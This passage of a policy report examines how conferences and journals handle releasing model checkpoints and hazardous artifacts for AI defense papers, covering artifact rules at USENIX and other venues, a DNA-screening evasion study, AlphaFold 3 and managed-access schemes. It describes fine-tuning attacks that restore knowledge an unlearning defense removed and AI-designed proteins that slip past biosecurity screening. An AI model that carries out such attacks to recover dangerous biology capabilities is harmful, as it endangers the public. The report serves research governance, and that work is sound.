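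One of these disagreements concerned a mathematical statement about values of a parameter α up to and including ⅔. One participant found that the statement held at 0.1, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5, and dismissed a miss near the upper end as slow convergence. ProCreations tested α = ⅔ and found that the statement failed. The judge accepted both logbooks because each had evidence for its conclusion. Verdicts apply to the logbook rather than the paper, as noted in the forum reply.

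### What a rerun can establish about a defense

The α dispute closely resembles a dispute over a defense, where one strong attack can refute a claim that several weak attacks seemed to confirm. If a conference decided by counting verdicts, it would wrongly uphold the claim when four weak attacks failed and one strong attack succeeded.

The wording of the claims determines much of what a reproduction tests. A challenge might extract "WMDP-Bio accuracy falls from 0.70 to 0.26" and "general utility falls by about 0.01" from the imaginary team's paper. An agent could confirm both by downloading Llama and running the team's training code, and its logbook would earn full marks even if no one had tried a tampering attack.

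If the list instead included "nobody can recover the knowledge by fine-tuning", an agent would have to attack the model to test that claim. Participants had some reason to try, because the challenge rewarded a falsification as much as a reproduction. But a rerun has a known target, while an attack may take days and end without a clear result, and unclear results earned nothing. Someone who wanted to climb the leaderboard would probably choose the rerun.

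Reruns can still expose serious faults in defense papers, especially if the tester changes a setting or two. A coding agent could find the fixed data order in RepNoise's code and the random-seed fault in TAR's for far less than a full reproduction would cost. An agent that checks proofs can also refute a mathematical guarantee of robustness without a model checkpoint.

The test's duration also matters. Abid describes counterexamples that participants missed because their experiments ended too soon. A short fine-tuning run could miss a failure of TAR in the same way.

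The challenge's rule on substitute models would be a problem for defense claims. Participants could replace a paper's base model with a similar open one, if the base model wasn't the paper's contribution, and still claim a full reproduction. This was sensible for papers that relied on expensive commercial models. But a defense that fails on a substitute may have worked on the original, so the result is better evidence of whether the method transfers than of whether the reported model was secure. An agent doesn't need a substitute model when the authors have released their checkpoint.

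Hugging Face's *Instructions & Tutorial for Authors* invited ICML authors to attach models and datasets to a public page for their paper. The accompanying list of papers has a separate column showing whether each paper has a model. Uploading was voluntary, and the challenge did not penalize authors who didn't upload a model.

The guide had a stricter rule for the agents, which had to publish all their scripts, datasets and checkpoints except things like passwords and temporary files. This is good practice for most papers, since it lets the original authors check whether the rebuild was faulty. But an agent that restored an unlearned model's knowledge of dangerous biology would also have had to publish the restored model, because the guide made no exception for hazardous results. As with ICML's public supplements, the added danger would depend mainly on whether the undefended base model was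 already public.

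## Security conferences that require artifacts and review exceptions

Security conferences regularly publish working attacks on real systems, so their organizers have had to decide how to handle artifacts that are dangerous to share. The USENIX Security Symposium has gone further than the other large security conferences. For its August 2026 meeting, it made releasing artifacts a condition of acceptance, but authors could ask to withhold material, and reviewers could refuse the request.

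### The 2026 procedure, step by step

Suppose the imaginary team had sent its unlearning paper to USENIX Security by the first deadline, August 26, 2025. USENIX required every paper on the security of machine learning to include a threat model describing who the attackers are, which parts of the system they can reach, and how general and practical the attack is. The team would have had to decide whether its attacker can fine-tune the model, which neither NeurIPS nor ICML specifically asks. It could still have left out the attacker's budget, such as a number of fine-tuning steps. USENIX also turned away machine learning papers with no relevance to systems security, so many unlearning papers would not have qualified.

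The paper would also have needed an Open Science appendix of up to one page, listing every artifact necessary to evaluate its contribution and explaining how reviewers could get it. USENIX rejected papers that lacked this appendix without reviewing them. Authors had to put the artifacts online at anonymous links by submission, so that reviewers could use them in judging the paper.

USENIX named models among its examples of artifacts but did not specifically require a paper about a defended model to include the checkpoint. The team could have listed only its training code and argued that its contribution was a method. That would have been risky, because a committee later checked whether the release covered the paper's main contributions.

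Authors who wanted to withhold an artifact had to explain why in the same appendix. USENIX's examples of reasons included licensing restrictions, nondisclosure agreements, harm to study participants, and the risk that someone would use an attack before defenses were in place. If reviewers disagreed with the explanation, the authors had to submit the artifact or the paper would not be published. An accepted reason excused only the item it covered, so a company with a proprietary dataset still had to share its source code.

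The team would have had a good reason to withhold the restricted biology passages but a weak case for withholding the unlearned checkpoint, because the original Llama model is already public. A copy the team had fine-tuned on dangerous text to test the defense would have been harder to judge. USENIX's examples came from ordinary security research and gave reviewers little help with a dangerous model.

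USENIX told authors on December 4, 2025 whether it had conditionally accepted their papers. Most then had a week to submit their artifacts again, with both the original anonymous link and a permanent copy under their own names. USENIX recommended Zenodo, a research archive, and did not accept GitHub or personal websites. For each submission, at least two members of an artifact evaluation committee checked that everything the authors had promised was permanently available and matched what the reviewers had been able to see. Authors learned the outcome on January 13, 2026, two days before their final papers were due.

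According to USENIX Security's *Submission instructions*, a paper lost its acceptance if its artifacts failed this check or arrived late. Papers were exempt if their authors had ticked a box marked "Artifact evaluation does not apply to this submission", so the conference relied on reviewers to notice if someone ticked it without good reason.

Nobody had to run the artifact at this stage, so the committee could confirm only that a checkpoint was the same file the authors had submitted in August. Authors could also apply for a check of whether the artifact worked and reproduced the main results. USENIX scheduled about four weeks for evaluators and authors to fix problems together, and let authors submit artifacts they could not make public. Evaluators had to keep all artifacts confidential and delete them afterwards.

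### Restricted repositories

For sensitive artifacts, USENIX recommended the restricted-access feature that archives such as Zenodo offer. The file has a permanent address, but people must request access. Authors could put sensitive items in one repository and everything else in a public one. If they restricted anything not sensitive, even after the evaluation, USENIX would withdraw the paper's acceptance.

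This is close to gated access for a hazardous checkpoint, and it preserves the exact model from the paper in case of a dispute. But USENIX set no criteria for admitting applicants, no deadline for answering them, and no appeal process, so a team that doubted its own defense could turn away the researcher most likely to break it.

The Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium (PETS) does not give its "available" badge to any artifact whose authors must approve requests by hand, according to its badge guide, *Badges*. Its 2026 *Call for Artifacts* asks everyone who submits an artifact to seek that badge "unless doing so would endanger someone". A PETS paper with a gated checkpoint would therefore lack the badge, and readers could easily see that it was missing.

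USENIX Security is less clear about exceptions. In *Badges*, the organizers reserve the "available" badge for artifacts that are permanently and publicly retrievable, yet they expect every accepted paper to qualify. A paper with public code and a restricted checkpoint could presumably carry the same badge as a fully open one. Under the conference's *Ethics and open science policy*, any paper whose artifacts are not public faces immediate rejection, and the policy mentions no exceptions. An author who read only that page might conclude that the conference would reject any paper with a hazardous checkpoint.

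### How the rule changed from 2025 to 2027

USENIX introduced its open science policy for the 2025 conference. Its *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2024) required authors to share artifacts by default but let them wait until after acceptance, so reviewers often had to judge a paper on the promise of a release. USENIX required a detailed justification for anything withheld and rejected papers without a satisfactory one, but did not specify who would decide. Its instructions for accepted papers also required the final paper to explain why an artifact was unavailable. USENIX could bar authors from future submission rounds for the worst violations, such as promising an artifact and never sharing it.

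The preliminary call from USENIX for the August 2027 conference changes the policy again.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When artifacts are due | After acceptance | With the paper | Three days after the paper |
| Basic rule | Share by default | Must share | "Encourage" release; anything submitted that can be public must become public |
| Withholding an artifact | Detailed justification | Justification that reviewers must accept | Explanation, with the artifact shown to reviewers if possible |
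| Dangers named as reasons | Ethical concerns, such as unpatched software flaws | The same, plus use of an attack before defenses are in place | "Adversarial risk" |
| Discussion of ethics | Required | Required | Strongly encouraged |
| Replication papers | Invited | Invited | Not accepted |

The 2027 USENIX call still requires an Open Science appendix and an explanation for anything missing, but it no longer includes the rule that authors must release an artifact or have the paper rejected if reviewers don't accept their reason for withholding it. Reviewers can presumably still count a weak explanation against a paper, but the call no longer specifies how much.

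"Adversarial risk" suits a hazardous model better than the example in USENIX's 2026 call, which concerns attacks that someone might use before defenses are in place. That concern ends once the defenses arrive, and the authors can then publish, but a model that can help someone make a weapon stays dangerous. However, USENIX does not define adversarial risk, so a team could also invoke it for a model that adds nothing to what is already public.

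Asking teams to show reviewers their private artifacts could prevent some of this abuse. An expert reviewer could attack a hazardous checkpoint before the paper came out, and a team could not hide a weak defense simply by declaring the model too dangerous to publish. USENIX limits access to the committee members who handle the paper, and they may use the artifact only for evaluation.

But the rules that keep reviewers anonymous are badly suited to dangerous files. Authors must provide anonymous links without tracking, so they cannot know who has downloaded the model. In the first round for 2027, the links had to work from August 28 to December 15, 2026.

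ACM CCS (2026), the Association for Computing Machinery's main security conference, reported in January that outsiders had downloaded about 500 papers and attachments without authorization from HotCRP, the submission software that USENIX also uses. USENIX papers contain the links to their artifacts, so anyone who stole a paper could follow its link to the checkpoint, unless the authors had protected it with a password sent separately.

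The chairs partly explained why they made the ethics appendix optional. They expect most papers to use established methods that need little ethical analysis, and they want authors and reviewers to focus on new or substantial risks. The call does not explain the softer wording on release. Together, the two changes could make it harder to judge a decision to withhold a hazardous model. In 2026, authors had to describe possible harms, what they had done about them and why they had decided to publish, so reviewers could compare that analysis with the reason for withholding an artifact. In 2027, a team can cite adversarial risk without providing that analysis, although reviewers may ask for it.

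The call also gives no reason for ending replication submissions, which in 2026 included studies that refute earlier results. Researchers who break a published defense could still present the work as a new attack, or as part of a larger paper that compares existing defenses. A study that only retests one defense and finds that it works would be harder to publish.

It is too early to see how the 2027 rules work in practice. First-round decisions were due on December 3, 2026, and the final papers are due in January.

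### Other security conferences

ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* for 2026 was about as strict as USENIX's during review. Authors had to provide artifacts if their contribution relied on an implementation or an experiment, as almost every defense paper's does. If an artifact was missing, they could explain why, and accepted reasons included the danger of releasing an attack method too early. Reviewers could still reject a paper if they could not evaluate a central claim without the missing artifact. If authors could not share everything, the organizers encouraged partial, synthetic or redacted versions.

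After acceptance, CCS only encourages authors to move their artifacts to a permanent public archive and to enter an optional evaluation. Its call does not make acceptance depend on either, so a reviewer might test a checkpoint that other researchers never see.

CCS also allows authors with artifacts over about one gigabyte to submit a representative sample. That works for a dataset, but a sixteenth of the imaginary team's checkpoint would be useless because a model can't run without the rest of its weights. The team would have to ask the chairs for storage space instead. The chairs say only that they may be able to provide it.

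The Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) has kept artifact evaluation optional for 2027. Its 2026 *Call for Artifacts* allowed proprietary models, did not require public release, and barred evaluators from keeping any part of an artifact. A team with a hazardous checkpoint could therefore have asked evaluators to confirm its results without publishing the model.

NDSS expected experiments to take at most a day on a desktop computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. The imaginary team's model weights alone would fill that memory. Authors who needed more could give evaluators remote access to their own machine, which would also avoid sending out copies of a hazardous model.

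For 2027, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy strongly encourages authors to enter an optional artifact evaluation. It will wait for a delayed release, for example until a software company has fixed a flaw, but it will not evaluate proprietary artifacts that will never become public. This rule keeps volunteers from spending time on artifacts other researchers cannot use. However, if the organizers applied it to a permanently hazardous checkpoint, no one outside the team would examine the model. The NDSS approach seems better for such a model because someone independent would run it, although readers would have to trust the evaluators.

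IEEE SaTML, a conference devoted to trustworthy machine learning, would be an obvious place for a checkpoint rule. It invited papers on "novel defenses for machine learning" for its fourth meeting, in March 2026. The short announcement does not mention artifacts, though the full submission rules might. SaTML is also missing from *Security Conferences*, a public tally of artifact evaluations at seven venues. That is only weak evidence that SaTML has no artifact evaluation, because the tally also omits CCS and IEEE S&P, which both run one.

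### What happened when sharing became mandatory

The number of artifacts at USENIX Security jumped in 2025, the first year of the open science policy. The figures below are from the same tally's *USENIX Security* page.

| Year | Artifacts | Functional | Results reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 114 | 98 (86%) | 65 (57%) |
| 2023 | 140 | 119 (85%) | 96 (69%) |
| 2024 | 142 | 126 (89%) | 99 (70%) |
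| 2025 | 394 | 204 (52%) | 150 (38%) |

The total barely changed between 2023 and 2024, so the new rule probably caused most of the increase. The tally does not give the number of accepted papers, so growth in the conference could also explain some of it. A count from April 2026, before USENIX had chosen the second round of papers, was 149.

The lower percentages in 2025 don't mean that artifacts got worse. Before the policy, evaluation was voluntary, and many authors who entered were probably confident that their code worked. In 2025, everyone with something to share had to go through the availability check, but only those who wanted the other two badges had to show that their artifacts worked. The 190 artifacts without a "functional" badge include an unknown number that nobody tried to run.

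There were 252 more available artifacts than in 2024, 78 more that evaluators judged functional and 51 more whose results they reproduced. The policy therefore seems to have given outsiders access to many more artifacts, with a smaller but still meaningful increase in working ones. USENIX does not require an artifact to work, be correct or include instructions to earn the "available" badge.

Voluntary evaluation has grown too. The tally lists 38 artifacts at NDSS in 2024, 63 in 2025 and 114 in 2026, when roughly 43% of the 265 accepted papers had an artifact evaluated. Evaluators judged 97 of the 114 functional and reproduced the results of 70, far higher shares than at USENIX in 2025. A voluntary scheme gets better-prepared artifacts from fewer teams, but it is poorly suited to checking defense claims because teams with doubts about their defense can stay out.

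To award the "reproduced" badge, evaluators repeat the authors' experiments and check whether the results support the main claims, within some tolerance. At USENIX, the authors also write the guide that links each claim to an experiment. Even this badge does not mean that anyone tried a new attack on a defense.

### Whether the artifacts stay usable

Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson, researchers at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (ISI), tested how easily artifacts with the highest badge can be reused (*Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, 2026). They collected 97 of these artifacts from PETS and the Annual Computer Security Applications Conference, some from 2020 and some from a recent year. Independent evaluators had already used each artifact to reproduce results from its paper.

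The researchers acted like newcomers who wanted to build on the work. They followed the published instructions, looked up problems online or asked AI tools, and did not contact the original authors. They generally gave each artifact an hour.

*Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse*, by Ballon, reports that 12 of 97 artifacts had disappeared or lacked essential parts. Another 23 needed hardware or software that the researchers did not assume an ordinary user would have. The researchers got 43 of the remaining 62 running within an hour. Only 23 were easy to reuse, meaning they took less than ten minutes of active work. Three artifacts had stopped working only four months after their evaluation.

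The headline result of 43 out of 97 (44%) understates how well the artifacts worked. An hour is a short time to learn someone else's software, and a researcher with the right hardware might have run some of the 23 that the team set aside. Among the artifacts that the team could fairly try, 69% ran. The study did not test whether the papers' conclusions were right or include USENIX Security. It does show that a badge awarded at publication does not guarantee that a stranger can use the artifact later.

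Defended language models would probably do worse on a test like this, because many need a powerful GPU and would count as requiring special resources. If a checkpoint were released, people would not have to train the model themselves, but they would still have to deal with outdated software.

Mirkovic and Balenson propose in *Living Artifacts*, a 2026 position paper, that researchers keep updating old artifacts on shared computing infrastructure while an archive preserves the published version. This would suit defense papers if researchers updated only the surrounding software and left the model weights unchanged.

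### Exceptions without a public record

USENIX requires authors to justify exceptions but publishes far more about badges than about those requests. Its calls, instructions and artifact tallies don't include how many authors asked to withhold an artifact, how often reviewers refused, or how many teams released the artifact after a refusal. In 2026, USENIX directed authors to a "between-cycle transparency report" from the program chairs on how they ran the conference and made decisions. Such reports would be a good place for yearly counts of exceptions.

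The badge lists don't help much in finding defense papers with restricted weights. *Results*, the list for IEEE S&P 2026, shows 56 available artifacts, of which 46 were functional and 37 reproduced. EnchTable, a method for transferring safety training to fine-tuned language models, has only the "available" badge. Authors decide what to include in an artifact, so the badge alone doesn't show whether EnchTable's contains model weights. A study of how well language models resist jailbreaks earned all three badges, but these don't show what kind of files its authors shared.

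At USENIX, a researcher could read the Open Science appendix of every published defense paper and count the reasons given for withholding weights. The count would include only reasons that reviewers accepted or overlooked. It would miss any paper that went unpublished because reviewers refused an exception and the authors would not release the model.

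## How journals have handled hazardous data and code

*Science* and *Nature* have both published papers on AI and biology without all of the data or code, and have left a fuller public record of their exceptions than USENIX has. For one paper, *Science* agreed to let a nonprofit decide who could have the sensitive material. *Nature* published Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 paper without any code, and its editor then had to defend the decision.

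### The *Science* paper on DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order screen each order for genes from known toxins and pathogens. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether freely available protein design software could rewrite dangerous proteins so that the screening tools missed them. The screening tools could not reliably detect the rewritten versions, so the team developed patches that caught many more. In WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall notes that the team made none of the proteins in a laboratory. The study therefore doesn't show whether they would have been harmful.

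The paper makes something close to a defense claim, because it reports that patched software resists a certain kind of evasion. An outsider testing this would need the rewritten sequences, a record of which ones the tools flagged, and preferably the code for generating more, but these would also be useful to someone trying to get a dangerous order past the screeners.

The team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organizations and policy experts about what to publish. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* reports that some urged full transparency and others restraint. The researchers submitted a manuscript that left out some sensitive details and explained why, but the peer reviewers asked for some of those details. Coauthor Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, says in a company podcast that this request prompted the team to propose permanent controlled access.

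The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, runs the scheme. The researchers decided what needed protection by considering marginal hazard, the harm a release would make possible beyond what people can already do with public tools and information. Because the design software was already public, they asked how much each item would help someone who wanted to do harm.

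The team sorted the restricted material into three tiers. The first is the rewritten sequences alone, which might save an attacker a little work. The second adds the screening results, which would save more. The third is the code, which would spare someone from building the whole system. The same comparison let the team publish more elsewhere, and the October 2025 paper includes a lot of information that was missing from the December 2024 preprint.

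A researcher who wants restricted material gives IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Tessa Alexanian, a coauthor who works at IBBIS, says the team thought about what would disqualify an applicant ("what gets you out") rather than what would qualify one. Applicants should usually succeed if they have a reason for wanting the data and either belong to a recognizable institution or have a good explanation for why they don't. IBBIS tells rejected applicants its reasons and invites them to reply if they disagree. Approved users sign an agreement that varies with the material and includes non-disclosure terms.

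The arrangement also provides for IBBIS to declassify material when the risk subsides, and for another organization to take over if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the program permanently. To Microsoft's knowledge, no leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to hazardous information before.

IBBIS is more independent than the authors would be if they handled requests themselves, but one of its staff members coauthored the paper and Microsoft paid for the program. These ties matter little if the authors want outsiders to find flaws in the patches. If a team doubted its own defense, a conference would want a custodian with fewer ties to that team.

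Microsoft's accounts date from the week of publication and give no figures for requests or approvals. Those figures, along with waiting times, would show whether access is as easy as Alexanian intended. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) describes an unnamed organization that was planning a very similar scheme for very similar material. The organization expected to spend staff time verifying each user, and possibly to pay lawyers to check its data agreements and compliance with export controls.

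In Science Media Centre Spain's *Efforts are being made to increase biosecurity in light of the possibility* (2025), Alfonso Valencia, a computational biologist in Barcelona, calls the decision to withhold software "further evidence of the weakness of these types of approaches". He is probably right that the patches will eventually stop working. The design tools in the study were two years old when the paper came out, and coauthor James Diggans would like someone to repeat the study every six months. But this is also a good reason to give outside testers access, which the scheme can do.

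According to WBHM, an earlier team used AI to design 40,000 molecules that might act like nerve agents, then published a warning without any of the structures. That may have been the right choice for a list of possible poisons, but it left outsiders with little to check.

### The *Nature* paper on AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of proteins and how they bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. When *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper in May 2024, readers got pseudocode, which describes an algorithm's steps but cannot be run. They could also use a website for noncommercial work, but it limited them to ten predictions a day and restricted which small molecules they could enter.

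*Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source* (Johnson, 2024) points out that *Nature*'s policy told authors to make "materials, data, code, and associated protocols promptly available to readers". The journal's editors reserve the right to decide whether authors must release all of a paper's code.

In the open letter *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and eight colleagues objected to *Nature* publishing the AlphaFold3 paper without its code. One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The scientists estimated that turning the pseudocode into working software would take months, and doubted that anyone could fully validate the result. They also could not use the AlphaFold3 website to test one of the paper's central claims, about new drug-like molecules. They thought the paper disclosed only enough for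 an announcement on a company website. By May 28, the letter had more than 1,000 signatures.

In Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability for Google DeepMind protein*, Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor in chief, said that the journal weighs many factors when it decides about code, "including the potential implications for biosecurity". She said that in such cases it works with authors on alternatives such as pseudocode, which reviewers can see. She was describing *Nature*'s general practice and did not say that biosecurity had decided the AlphaFold 3 case. In a May 22 editorial, *Nature* added that publishing peer-reviewed work from private companies promotes the sharing and checking of knowledge.

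DeepMind gave a commercial reason. Pushmeet Kohli, its head of AI science, told a *Nature* reporter that the company wanted AlphaFold 3 to be accessible while "not compromising" the ability of its spinoff, Isomorphic Labs, "to pursue commercial drug discovery". After the letter appeared, Kohli promised that academics would be able to download the model within six months. In November 2024, DeepMind released the code and let academic researchers apply for the weights.

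Commercial interest seems to explain most of the withholding. Johnson, a doctoral student in computational protein engineering, found no statement from DeepMind giving biosecurity as a reason. The closest was a line in its press release about working with 50 experts to understand the model's capabilities and potential risks. DeepMind did cite misuse in 2023, when it released the source code for an earlier model, AlphaMissense, but withheld parts of the model to "prevent use in potentially unsafe applications".

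The later access rules also suggest a commercial motive. According to Carter and Butchello, people can download AlphaFold 3's weights if they show an academic or other noncommercial affiliation. This protects Isomorphic from competitors, but it would be an odd way to protect the public, because a drug company with good security can be a safer user than a careless university lab. Still, DeepMind sought advice on risks, so safety may also have been a reason for the decision.

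In both cases, a reviewer asked for something the authors had withheld. At *Science*, the request led to a permanent access scheme, and the authors had to consider what someone could do with each item. At *Nature*, the reviewer never got the code, and the public heard about biosecurity only when the editor answered complaints. If a conference accepts "biosecurity" as a reason for withholding material without asking for an explanation like the one the *Science* authors gave, it will struggle to tell whether the material is hazardous or the authors are protecting a commercial interest.

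### Managed access to biological AI tools

The *Science* authors designed their arrangement for one paper. Carter and Butchello wrote a more general framework, covering AI tools trained on biological data, for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organization. They first interviewed developers, funders and biosecurity experts. Under the framework, who gets access depends on the tool's risk and on whether people would receive the full model or only use it through an interface.

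| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use an interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general protein or genome model that nobody has validated by experiment | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a virus common in gene therapy | The same users, if they have a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
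| 4, high | Learned from genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new laboratory data on how variants behave | The same users, if they have a specific project that needs it | The same users, if they have a reason |

The level 1 example comes close to describing AlphaFold 3. Carter and Butchello treat broad applicability as a risk factor, so the model arguably belongs at level 2, but a drug company could have the full model even at that level. This is more evidence that DeepMind's restrictions had little to do with hazard.

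The checks get stricter as the risk rises. For an "identifiable, legitimate" user, the host confirms an affiliation and an email address or phone number. If the user also needs a reason for access, the host might make a video call or look at government identification, and check for publications or other links to the scientific community. For a specific project, it would also verify the plans, for example by reading grant documents or contacting a colleague. Several people interviewed for the framework worried that such checks favor well-known institutions over newer and poorer ones. One said that some scientists may be reluctant to identify themselves because their research could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

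The month after the framework came out, Yassif wrote for NTI that the organization would next define its risk tiers more clearly and work with partners on a platform to demonstrate managed access. For now, a conference could borrow the framework's categories but would have to find its own host.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

A second proposal from 2026 would control the data that people use to train such tools. Doni Bloomfield and others outlined it in *Science* in February, and *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail. The proposal divides biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, from 0 to 4. Level 0 contains the vast majority of data and has no restrictions. Level 4 covers data on virus variants that are more dangerous than the natural strains and come from families likely to cause human pandemics.

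At level 1, users would go through managed access and the host would keep logs. Level 2 adds accreditation of the user's identity, level 3 requires approval of the particular use, and level 4 requires screening in advance. At the top two levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where they run their code on the data and can take out only checked results. OpenSAFELY in England already gives researchers access to health records this way.

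The proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues covers disputes more fully than the other schemes. They cite complaints that the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, and that its refusals are difficult or impossible to appeal. Under their proposal, researchers would classify their own data before collecting it, and a local or regional committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. An independent national board would write the rules and review the most worrying kinds of experiment itself. Anyone ruled against could appeal to a separate neutral body.

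They also want rules that leave little room for judgment. They criticize a US policy for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, yet they define their own levels 1 to 4 by what data are "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system. They acknowledge that the levels are preliminary and leave the board to write objective definitions. A conference would have the same difficulty defining a hazardous checkpoint.

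Some of their evidence is directly relevant to defenses that remove dangerous knowledge. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data, and the model did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. It improved when some of the researchers behind the data levels fine-tuned it on human-infecting viruses. The danger of a released checkpoint therefore depends partly on what data an attacker can get for further training. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controlling such data would reduce concerns about releasing models openly.

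This works only for data that are not yet public. The proposal covers newly created data, and Yassif thinks removing data already online is probably futile. Controls on new virus data would not stop someone from restoring the imaginary team's Llama model with published biology papers.

Jassi Pannu, who helped write the proposal, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that legitimate researchers should have the data but "we shouldn't be posting it anonymously on the internet". Security conferences require almost the opposite of what she recommends when they ask for anonymous links during review.

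The controls could also slow urgent work. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift them for pathogens that are causing a serious outbreak. But a University of Virginia academic argues in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) that in January 2020 an expert panel would have had to decide whether to lift them before anyone knew how far the virus would spread. Defense papers rarely involve such emergencies, but a developer about to publish a model's weights may need to know within days whether its safeguard works.

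### Applying these schemes to checkpoints

Much of this would work for a defense paper. The imaginary team could divide its artifacts as the *Science* authors did and make a separate case for each one it wanted to withhold, whether code, restricted passages, the unlearned checkpoint or a copy retrained on dangerous text. Some security conferences allow restricted repositories, where authors can turn away their toughest critics. An outside custodian would solve that problem. Written reasons for refusal, a deadline and an appeal would help a tester whom the custodian turned down.

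Some of this approach would need to change for model weights, because recipients can retrain them. A successful attack on an unlearned model restores its dangerous biology knowledge, so the tester may end up with a more hazardous model than the one the custodian approved. Carter and Butchello recommend licenses that forbid users to pass on tools at risk levels 3 and 4. A license for a hazardous checkpoint would also need to specify who may keep a restored model, where, and for how long.

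Carter and Butchello often prefer an interface because the host can watch how people use the tool and keep its safeguards in place. They suggest, for instance, that a general tool could flag requests for designs related to a high-risk pathogen. Someone testing whether a model has forgotten dangerous biology would constantly set off these flags. Some interfaces let users fine-tune a model, but the host's safeguards might block the training a tester needs to try.

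They also suggest that code alone may be enough for a journal to judge a developer's contribution. That is reasonable for a new model design, but for a defense it brings back the attribution problem.

A trusted research environment suits hostile testing better. The tester would send attack code to the host, which would run it on the checkpoint and release only the scores. Bloomfield and colleagues would forbid exporting the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data, and a host could apply the same rule to a model that a tester had restored. They warn that these environments are expensive, partly because theirs would need enough secure computing power to train large AI models, but fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model takes far less. The host would need to let testers choose their own attacks and run many variations.

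The *Science* scheme uses non-disclosure terms to stop people from passing on sequences and code. In a dispute over a defense, such terms must leave testers free to publish that an attack worked and how often, even if they leave out the model's answers. Otherwise, the team behind the defense could use the agreement to hide a failure.

Time would be a bigger obstacle for a conference than for a journal. Bruce Wittmann, the *Science* paper's lead author, says that the screening companies patched the flaw within a week or two and that his team wrote the first paper within a month. Deciding what to release, and how, took another 18 months to nearly two years. NeurIPS 2026 had 141 days between its submission deadline and its decisions. If one in a thousand of the previous year's main-track submissions had included a request to withhold a hazardous model, the chairs would have had to settle about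 22 requests at once.

Wittmann's team started from nothing, which most of those 22 teams would not need to do. Wittmann hopes the example will save other researchers the same delay. A conference could save more time by choosing a custodian and drafting the agreements before the deadline, and by having authors classify their own artifacts, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose for data. Experts would still need to check the classifications, and a journal editor can wait for their advice much more easily than a conference with a fixed date.

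Someone would also have to pay for the custodian. Microsoft could endow a permanent program for a single paper, but few university labs could. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), an earlier post by the Virginia academic, adds that most promotion committees credit openly released code and models but would not credit a managed release in the same way. If a conference wants authors to use a custodian, it may have to cover the cost and give a gated checkpoint the same recognition as a public one.

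A custodian could approve most testers quickly if universities and companies vouched for their own researchers, as *Know your scientist* proposes for biological AI tools. Independent researchers would need another way to get access.

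## How a checkpoint requirement could be written

A custodian can control who receives a sensitive model only if the authors hand it over. No one seems to have published a proposal that machine learning conferences require the checkpoint behind every defense claim. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, by four computer scientists at Oxford (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), comes closest.

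The proposal covers claims that a highly capable general-purpose model is below a danger threshold, adequately safeguarded or fit to release. Authors would list each claim in an inventory, describe the model version and test conditions, and assign the claim to a tier.

| Tier | When it applies | What authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release adds no material risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules, data or substitutes for them, and a version or checkpoint identifier | Ordinary empirical conclusions |
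| Controlled | Public release is risky but confidential review is feasible | Private access for a panel or approved auditors, and a public summary | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | A public explanation of the restriction | Background only, not a conclusion that a model is safe to release |

Readers who have only an identifier know which model the authors tested but cannot attack it. Vishwarupe and colleagues list a checkpoint among the artifacts needed to evaluate some kinds of claim, and their sample submission for the controlled tier includes instructions for accessing one. A private panel might therefore get the weights of a risky model, while the public might get only the name of a safe one.

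The imaginary team's paper might also fall outside the proposal. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, and Meta trained Llama-3-8B on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations

That is about one-fourteenth of the threshold. Smaller models count if a paper reports any evaluation of whether they help people make biological weapons, but reviewers could disagree about whether a multiple-choice biology test is such an evaluation.

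Under the proposal, NeurIPS would phase in the scheme over three years. It would add five checklist questions in the first year, have a confidential panel review at most five papers in the second, and introduce labels and penalties in the third. No one seems to have published a reply to the proposal. A rule for defense claims would have to combine parts of the proposal with requirements that other venues already enforce.

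### Which claims would count

Vishwarupe and colleagues would judge whether a claim is in scope by what authors argue in the abstract, conclusion or policy implications. A similar test would suit defense papers. Authors would have to release a checkpoint if their title, abstract or conclusion claims that a trained model resists an attack or has lost a capability. Reviewers could apply this test just by reading the paper, and authors who didn't want to release a model could drop the claim.

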